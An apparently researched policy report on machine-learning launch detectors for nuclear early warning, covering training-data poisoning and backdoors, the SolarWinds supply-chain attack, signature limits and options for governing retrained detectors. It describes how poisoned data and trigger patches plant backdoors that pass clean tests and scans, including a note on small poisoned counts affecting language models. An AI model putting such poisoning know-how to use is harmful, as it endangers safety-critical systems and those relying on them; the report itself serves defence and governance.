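Object detectors have been harder to poison. Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They put a visible patch on some of the training images and labelled the objects in them as trucks, so that the detector would later mistake anything with the patch for a truck. They tested two detectors, but only one at the 20 per cent poisoning level, and the table gives the attacker's best result at each level. The F1 score combines missed and false detections. Detectors that had not been poisoned scored about 94 to 95 per cent.

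| Training images poisoned | Highest attack success | F1 on clean images in that test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 88% |
| 30% | 39% | 80% |
| 40% | 52% | 72% |

An evaluator would probably notice the damage at 40 per cent. In many cases, the detectors also mistook unmarked objects for trucks about as often as marked ones, so part of the attack's apparent success was general damage. *BadDet+* (2026) reports that earlier attacks on object detectors still failed in some cases even with a much larger share of poisoned data. Other attacks need much less poisoned data. The one in *CIS-BA* (2025) worked once the share exceeded 0.9 per cent.

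*Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten sites that jointly trained a classifier to recognise military and other vehicles in radar images. Each site kept its own images and shared only its changes to the model, which a central computer averaged. When one site was malicious, 85.2 per cent of images with the trigger fooled the classifier, although it still classified 92.8 per cent of ordinary images correctly. The paper's defence, which gives less weight to sites whose changes look suspicious, cut the attack's success rate to 2.8 per cent. With three malicious sites, the rate under this defence was 10.2 per cent.

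Joint training might appeal to allies who would rather not share raw sensor data. But the central computer never receives their images, so it cannot inspect them for signs that a site has been corrupted.

### From documents to launches

The image results do not contradict those for text. Poisoning 30 per cent of 1,456 images means poisoning up to 437, more than the 250 documents that were enough for a language model. But neither Liezenga's team nor Hou's tested a fixed number of poisoned images in increasingly large training sets, so it is unclear whether a fixed number would be enough for a sensor. No public experiment appears to have used infrared missile warning data.

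Outsiders also have less access to a launch detector's training data than to a language model's. Language models learn from web pages that almost anyone can write, while a launch detector learns mainly from the government's own recordings and simulations.

How easily an attacker could hide corrupted examples also depends on the size of each category. Sodders's figures imply about 78,000 potential missile events a year, of which 65 are real. Someone could hide 250 corrupted false tracks fairly easily, because they would be only 0.3 per cent of the total. Adding 250 fake launches would nearly quintuple the number of real ones, and an analyst would surely notice. Even changing the labels on five real launches would affect 8 per cent of that category. A count of 250 corrupted examples therefore should not become a safety limit for warning detectors. The more useful finding is that corrupting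 a tiny share of the data can be enough, so a developer's assurance that nearly all of it is clean means very little.

### The SolarWinds update of 2020

The best-known attack through a trusted update used Orion, network management software made by the Texas company SolarWinds. The attack did not involve machine learning. Hackers broke into the system that built Orion and inserted hostile code during the build, leaving the company's stored source code unchanged. SolarWinds then signed the finished updates with its genuine certificate and released them between March and June 2020.

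Fewer than 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The hackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to the White House. FireEye, a security company, discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The SolarWinds update caused no crash to alert customers, unlike CrowdStrike's faulty file of 2024. A programmer reading the stored source code would have found nothing wrong, and the update passed the signature check at each customer's site. Customers who installed updates promptly, normally a sensible habit, were more likely to let the hackers in.

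The nine months before discovery matter for rollback because restoring the previous version removes hostile code only if that version predates the intrusion. If engineers updated a detector every three months and kept only the last two versions, both could be corrupt by the time anyone discovered the intrusion. Engineers therefore need to keep much older versions of warning software as well.

### What a valid signature proves

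A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since the holder of a secret key signed it. The signer first reduces the file to a short checksum called a hash:

```
corrupted data → training → parameter file W

developer:  h = hash(W)
            s = sign(h, secret key)

site:       h′ = hash(received file)
            check(h′, s, public key) → valid
```

The signature check passes if the site received exactly the file that the developer signed. It doesn't examine the training data, so a model trained on corrupted recordings also passes. NORAD's 1980 error check had a similar limit.

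Signing the training data as well shows that the recordings and labels have not changed since they were signed, but not that they were right. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance carried by New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ), likewise notes that hashes and signatures on published datasets do not reveal changes made before publication.

### Official guidance on training data

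On 22 May 2025, American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies published joint guidance on protecting AI data. The US cyber security agency, CISA, encouraged defence contractors and owners of national security systems to review it (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). In March 2026, agencies from eight countries issued broader guidance on AI suppliers, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes as an expansion of an earlier edition. New Zealand's cyber security centre carries this broader guidance, which refers readers to the 2025 guidance for data security.

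NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends a signed record of where data came from, with old entries that can't be altered when new ones are added. Whoever changes a recording signs the change. Before each training run, the team checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the team stops the run and audits the whole database.

A signed record of changes should reveal when an outsider edits stored recordings. An insider with permission to edit would leave a valid, signed entry. The record would later identify that person, but only if somebody first noticed that the entry was false.

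Separating duties makes sabotage by an insider harder. If one person labels the recordings, another trains the model, a third holds the test data and a fourth controls the signing key, a corrupt employee needs either an accomplice or a change subtle enough to get past the others. The Air Force already applies a similar principle to certified missile software, which nobody may handle alone. The main difficulty for a small, secret programme is finding enough people with security clearances who understand the detector.

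If training is repeatable, a second team can expose tampering with the training run by training a model on the same records and comparing its parameters with the original's. Where rounding differs between processors, the team compares the models' behaviour instead. An independent rebuild of Orion from the stored source code could have revealed the inserted code in the same way. Repeating the training does not detect corrupt data, because the second team would train on the same data and produce the same corrupt model.

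Both sets of guidance therefore also suggest training several models on different data and comparing their answers. This works best when the corruption comes from one source and affects only one model. For missile warning, dividing 65 real events a year among five models would leave each with only 13, so the models might disagree only because each was trained on too little data.

### Tests and scans for poisoned data

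Test data kept from the training team can expose a detector that has become worse in general, but it is much less likely to expose a backdoor. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) explains that a model with a backdoor has low error on clean test data it has never seen. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025), poisoning did not significantly reduce the overall accuracy of software that checks whether a camera is viewing a live face, so an administrator would have had little reason to suspect anything. If none of the test recordings contain the trigger, adding more recordings of the same kind will not expose the backdoor.

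The testers also have to protect their own data. NCSC-NZ warns that a comparison is invalid if someone has poisoned the reference data too. An intruder who could change both the training data and the reference data could cause the test to count the detector's wrong answers as correct.

Scanning the training data is another possible defence. Liezenga and colleagues built a program that looks for areas of an image that are unusually hard to reconstruct. On the military images, the program rated a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 94 per cent of the time, which is a good result for visible patches. But suppose a scanner for missile data caught 85 per cent of poisoned recordings and flagged 10 per cent of clean ones. Among a year's 78,000 events, 250 of them poisoned, it would catch about 213 but also flag nearly 7,800 clean recordings, and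 analysts would have to sort through them all.

Some of NSA's advice needs adapting for attack warning. NSA recommends removing suspicious outliers before training, but the first recording of a new missile may be an outlier, so analysts should examine such recordings before anyone discards them. NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. Experiments by Souly and colleagues, published five months later, suggest this may not work against backdoors.

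The guidance treats an abrupt change in a model's inputs or performance as a more likely sign of attack than a gradual one. This is reasonable for many office systems, but a warning detector's inputs can change abruptly because a new satellite has entered service or a war has begun. An adversary could also change its test launches gradually over several years.

### Closed networks, suppliers and insiders

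Officials could argue that these attacks are unlikely because warning systems run on closed military networks, and that argument is strong against outsiders. According to the NSA, someone can often gain enough control of a public dataset to poison it for about $1,000, because such datasets include material from websites whose owners have let them lapse. An outsider can't buy control of a protected library of satellite recordings this way. Liezenga and colleagues add that finding an effective patch took trial and error on the detector itself, which an adversary presumably couldn't do unnoticed.

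The SolarWinds case also gives the argument some support. The Energy Department, which oversees the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, found the hostile code on its business networks but said the code had not affected essential national security work.

A closed network still has to receive software, and FORGE combines work from several companies. Liezenga and colleagues write that the use of public datasets and pre-trained models is spreading to military systems, because development without them takes far longer and is sometimes impossible. If a supplier trained its model on poisoned public data, the parameter file could already contain a backdoor when it reached the closed network. Closing the network also doesn't protect against an employee who already has access, or against data from an adversary's own launches, which enters through the sensors.

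The likelihood of such attacks is hard to estimate. NCSC-NZ states that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data but gives no details of a case, and none of the publicly known false alarms in nuclear warning came from sabotage. A closed network probably keeps out most attackers. The rest are likely to be foreign intelligence services, which have the money and patience to recruit an insider or break into a supplier, and the strongest reasons to attack a nuclear warning system.

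## Proposals for governing retrained warning detectors

No government appears to have published a rule specifically for retraining a nuclear warning detector. The closest American rules cover weapons or the decision to use them, and most outside proposals deal with AI in nuclear command as a whole. Together, these rules and proposals suggest four ways to treat a retrained detector: keep it out of attack assessment, lock it and requalify every new version in full, approve a narrow range of changes in advance, or update it often under automated tests.

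### What existing rules require after a change

The most detailed American rule on retesting is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). After a weapon has passed its initial operational test, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation when feasible, and look for new "operating states", meaning conditions the system could not previously be in. The Pentagon's operational test director can order extra tests of each new state.

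Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves, generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms have changed so much that the earlier approvals no longer cover them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

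The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not govern a detector that only reports launches. Even if it applied, it would be poorly suited to retraining. A retrained detector still searches, tracks and reports, so testers looking for new operating states could find none even if the detector had stopped recognising one type of missile. The directive also does not define a substantial difference between algorithms, so an engineer could argue that a retrained network is the same algorithm because its code is unchanged, or a new one because all its parameters are different.

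*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating software as a weapon system in its own right if it fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. Launch detection software would probably fall outside that definition because it doesn't select targets.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a successor, and Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version on 16 September.

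The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor therefore could not install a retrained detector in secret, but the government could still approve a whole class of changes in advance. Trump also ordered a policy for AI in national security systems, standard test methods and a classified annex, any of which might cover warning systems.

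The memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons. The memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a President's decision on using nuclear weapons. "Informing" could reasonably include attack warning, so the public rules may now protect less of the warning process than in 2024.

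Congress has focused on the decision to use force. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section sets no test for a detector that changes while in use. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the next defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. That provision would not settle who approves a new version of a sensor's software either.

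The nuclear states' promises have the same limit, because none of them restricts how often a government can install a new detector. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to always keep a human "in the loop" for using nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, and that year it joined Britain and France in a statement on maintaining human control of launches. Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed human control over the decision in November 2024, though Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that their understanding is nonbinding. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), terms such as "human control" still have no shared definition.

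### Four ways to treat a retrained detector

A ban would keep learned components out of attack assessment, the step that turns detections into a judgement that an attack is under way. No government appears to have adopted one, and published proposals tend to be narrower. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Guerra (2025) calls for a law against full autonomy as part of a wider strategy. Lin (2025) recommends that states manage the risks of machine learning partly through self-imposed limits. The best argument for a ban is that nobody can measure how often a learned detector would miss part of a real attack, whereas engineers can at least read a rule written by hand.

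Hand-written software also has a poor record, including the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and it may handle thousands of potential events a month poorly. Supporters of a ban can reply that it only needs to cover the final judgement, so learned filters could still label tracks earlier in the process. This works only if the filter cannot hide a track from the crew. A ban might also affect equipment already in use. Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* states that early-warning sensors already use "simpler forms of AI", which may or may not include learned detectors.

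The second possibility is to allow only locked models and requalify each new version in full. The nearest existing practice is the Air Force's requirement that missile software pass independent analysis and testing before anyone loads it. The case for full requalification is that test results are evidence only about the version tested, and retraining can change every parameter.

If a country fields a missile that the locked detector cannot recognise, crews must wait through a year of requalification for a detector that can. Supporters of locking detectors can reply that commanders can tell crews about a known weakness and rely more on radar in the meantime. That is a good answer for a noisy new sensor but a much weaker one for a new missile, because radar usually detects a launch later than a satellite does.

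The FDA can approve a narrow range of changes to a medical device in advance, and nobody appears to have publicly proposed doing the same for attack warning. Officials could then set the limits before anyone has a stake in getting a particular version approved. New types of missile would still be the main difficulty. The plan could exclude them, since commanders who did not have to review routine recalibrations would have more time for difficult cases. The range would have to stay narrow, but each uneventful update would make widening it more tempting.

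Updating detectors frequently, under automated tests and monitoring, lets engineers correct a dangerous fault within days of finding it. This approach is closest to the Pentagon's general software policy, although Pentagon leaders have not publicly proposed it for nuclear attack assessment. Directive 3000.09 already requires testers of AI weapons to confirm that the algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data".

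Automated tests cover only failures that someone thought to test for, so this approach relies heavily on monitoring. In October 2026 GAO reported on a survey of ten officials who were building AI tools and weapons for the Pentagon. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The survey was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Officials could make monitoring a condition of every release, but they would first have to hire people to do it.

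### One retraining request, as an illustration

The following request and all its figures are invented. A new satellite is causing the detector in service to report 1,500 false tracks a month. Engineers retrain the detector on the satellite's data and test both versions on 120 recorded launches. The old version misses six. The new version catches five of those but misses three that the old version caught, including a submarine launch, so it misses four in all. It would also remove 30 per cent of the false tracks.

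| Regime | Who decides | Evidence | Time | If the versions disagree about a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on learned detectors | Commanders refuse the request and order a hand-written filter | Code review and replays of the filter | 8 months | Analysts compare them on recordings only; warnings do not change |
| Full requalification | Strategic Command and NORAD | Replays, simulated raids and a year of shadow running | 14 months | The old version's report goes out, and analysts investigate the new version's answer |
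| Approval in advance | An outside tester applies the commanders' written limits | Total errors, plus a list of launches that no version may miss | 3 weeks | A miss on the list keeps the old version in service |
| Frequent updates | The officer in charge of the release | Automated tests of average accuracy, then live monitoring | 3 days | Both versions run, and an officer examines the conflict |

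Under a ban, the detector already in service would also be hand-written, and the engineers would have trained the new one as an experiment. Under the advance plan, the submarine launch is on the list, so the new version fails after three weeks. The engineers can retrain it or ask the commanders for a separate decision. With frequent updates, the same version enters service after three days because its averages are better.

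The evidence that the retrained version catches more launches is very weak. The two versions disagree on eight launches, split five to three, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 73 per cent of the time if they were equally accurate. The evidence that it produces fewer false tracks is much stronger, and this reduction would save the crew 450 checks a month. Waiting 14 months for full requalification would therefore mean about 6,300 extra checks.

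Running both versions can catch a launch that only the new one misses, but only if officers examine the tracks on which the two disagree. Those include every false track that the old version reports and the new one rejects, so officers who examine them all would still make the 450 checks, about 15 a day, that the update would otherwise remove. They could examine only the disagreements in areas where submarines operate, but they would then accept the risk of a new miss elsewhere. Running both versions is therefore more useful as a trial, or as protection for a few kinds of launch, than as a permanent way to reduce the crew's work.

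### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, nuclear policy researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, propose in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that governments agree on a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch, for example 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Each country could then choose its own mix of AI and other technology, as long as its whole command system stayed below the limit.

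The proposals take the regulation of nuclear power stations as their model. Early American rules mostly prescribed safety equipment without estimating how likely each accident was. From 1975, engineers mapped the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and calculated their probabilities. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that the probability of a large release of radioactive material should be less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year of a reactor's operation.

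Saltini and Pan argue that promises of human control do not guarantee a low risk, because people may trust a machine too much or may reject a correct warning. Not every nuclear-armed state has made such a promise either, and nobody has a simple way to verify one. They suggest using an event tree, which starts with false threat data and multiplies the probabilities that each later safeguard fails. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

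```
detector falsely reports an attack       0.1 a year
second sensor fails to contradict it   × 1/1,000
crew fails to catch the error          × 1/100
leaders launch because of it           × 1/100
accidental launches                    = 1 in 100,000,000 a year
```

This is a tenth of the limit, though a full assessment would have to add every other way a launch could start by accident. The estimate also depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If a fault in a shared computer affects both sensors, the second might fail to contradict one in ten of the first sensor's false reports. The risk would then be 1 in 1,000,000 a year, ten times the limit, even though the detector had not changed.

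Experience cannot confirm a figure this low. By the 3/n rule, showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000,000 a year would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch. The American system has had warning radars since 1960, and 66 years without an accidental launch rule out only a risk above about 1 in 22 a year. Event trees suit this situation because engineers can measure the parts of a sequence that has never happened as a whole. Reactor engineers, for example, can learn from failures of similar pumps and valves at many plants. For nuclear warning, crews' false alarm records and exercises give some evidence about the first three numbers in the tree, but there is hardly any evidence about how leaders would react to a convincing false report in a crisis.

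Saltini and Pan accept that such methods are weak on human and organisational causes, and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence or unacceptably high even at its lowest. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate. This is a reasonable case for the research, but a limit nobody can check would be a poor basis for approving a detector.

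A warning detector that never reported anything would easily meet a limit on accidental launches. Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear weapons being used, might cover missed detections, but their example of a measurable limit does not. A rule for detectors would need a separate limit on missed detections, for which there is even less evidence.

The method is more useful for comparing two versions. If retraining raises the rate of false attack reports by 50% and the later safeguards work as well as before, the risk of an accidental launch through that sequence also rises by 50%, whatever the other three numbers are. Testers can measure the change in false reports without knowing how a President would behave. They would still have to check that the new false reports are no more convincing than the old ones and no more likely to be confirmed by the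 second sensor.

Later proposals take up parts of the idea. The Federation of American Scientists paper calls for the US government to develop its own risk assessment framework for AI in nuclear command, which would not need another state's agreement. Lin stresses that international agreements on AI restrictions are hard to verify. A numerical limit would also be hard to verify, because the United States would have to trust China's event tree. The numbers in that tree would also reveal the weaknesses of China's warning system.

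### Change logs, independent review and notices to other states

Change logs are the easiest of these measures to introduce, because the Pentagon already requires something similar. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams that use AI to generate or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It also requires people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The rule covers AI used as a programming tool, but the same record would suit a retrained detector if it also listed the result on every test case, since versions and datasets alone would not show that the new version misses a submarine launch.

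Independent review would be harder to arrange. Trump's memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable for AI, and the three officials who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 all work for the Pentagon. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer, urged policymakers at a congressional hearing in September to consider whether AI decisions can be audited afterwards, Military Times reported. For a warning detector, an auditor from outside the contractor and the two commands would need a security clearance, access to the held-back test cases and the power to stop a release, because comments alone would have little influence close to a deadline.

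No public proposal appears to ask states to notify each other when they retrain a warning detector. The closest precedent is a 1971 agreement on incidents, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. With similar notice of a new detector, the other side could postpone an unusual missile test until the crews using the detector had some experience with it.

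The objection to announcing changes to a warning system is that it would tell an adversary when operators were least familiar with the system. A government could reduce this risk by announcing changes only after a trial period, or by describing a past false alarm once engineers had fixed the cause. Notices of missile launches reveal less about the warning system and also help analysts label recordings correctly, but they still have to reach the right people, as the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident showed.

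### Delay or change as the greater danger

People who favour frequent updates tend to worry more about the old detector, while those who favour a locked model worry more about the new one. The Pentagon has recently taken the first view on drone defences. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memorandum also bars the military services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

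Approving changes quickly makes sense where drones attack often, because commanders soon learn whether the equipment works. The case for it is much weaker in nuclear warning, where a new kind of miss could remain hidden for years. The Patriot failure of 1991 supports both speed and caution, since the correction arrived a day late and an earlier hurried change had probably helped to cause the fault.

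How long commanders should wait before installing a retrained detector depends mainly on why the engineers want to retrain it. In the invented request, the crew only has to do some extra checks during the delay, so the commanders can wait. If the old detector could not recognise a missile that a hostile country had already deployed, waiting a year might be more dangerous than installing an imperfect version. A single waiting period would be wrong for one of these cases. Commanders could instead require engineers to describe in each request the harm that the old version would do in the meantime and any way for the crew to work around it.

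### How far later human checks permit looser control

Some people would accept looser control of the detector because officers and other sensors check its reports before anyone acts. Even if the detector falsely reported an attack once a year, ten times as often as assumed, that sequence in the event tree would only just reach the limit. The public record of false alarms partly supports this argument, since people recognised in time that every one was false.

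But the later checks may change when the detector does. If retraining halved the number of false reports, but officers came to trust the detector so much that they missed one error in 20 instead of one in 100, false reports would get past them two and a half times as often as before. Guerra lists this tendency, called automation bias, among the dangers of AI in nuclear command. At the September hearing, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point about targeting: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

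Commanders could put simulated detector errors into exercises before and after each update and measure how many the officers catch. The results might justify a looser limit on false alarms. They could not justify a looser limit on missed launches unless the officers also had the raw sensor data and enough time to find a launch the detector had missed.
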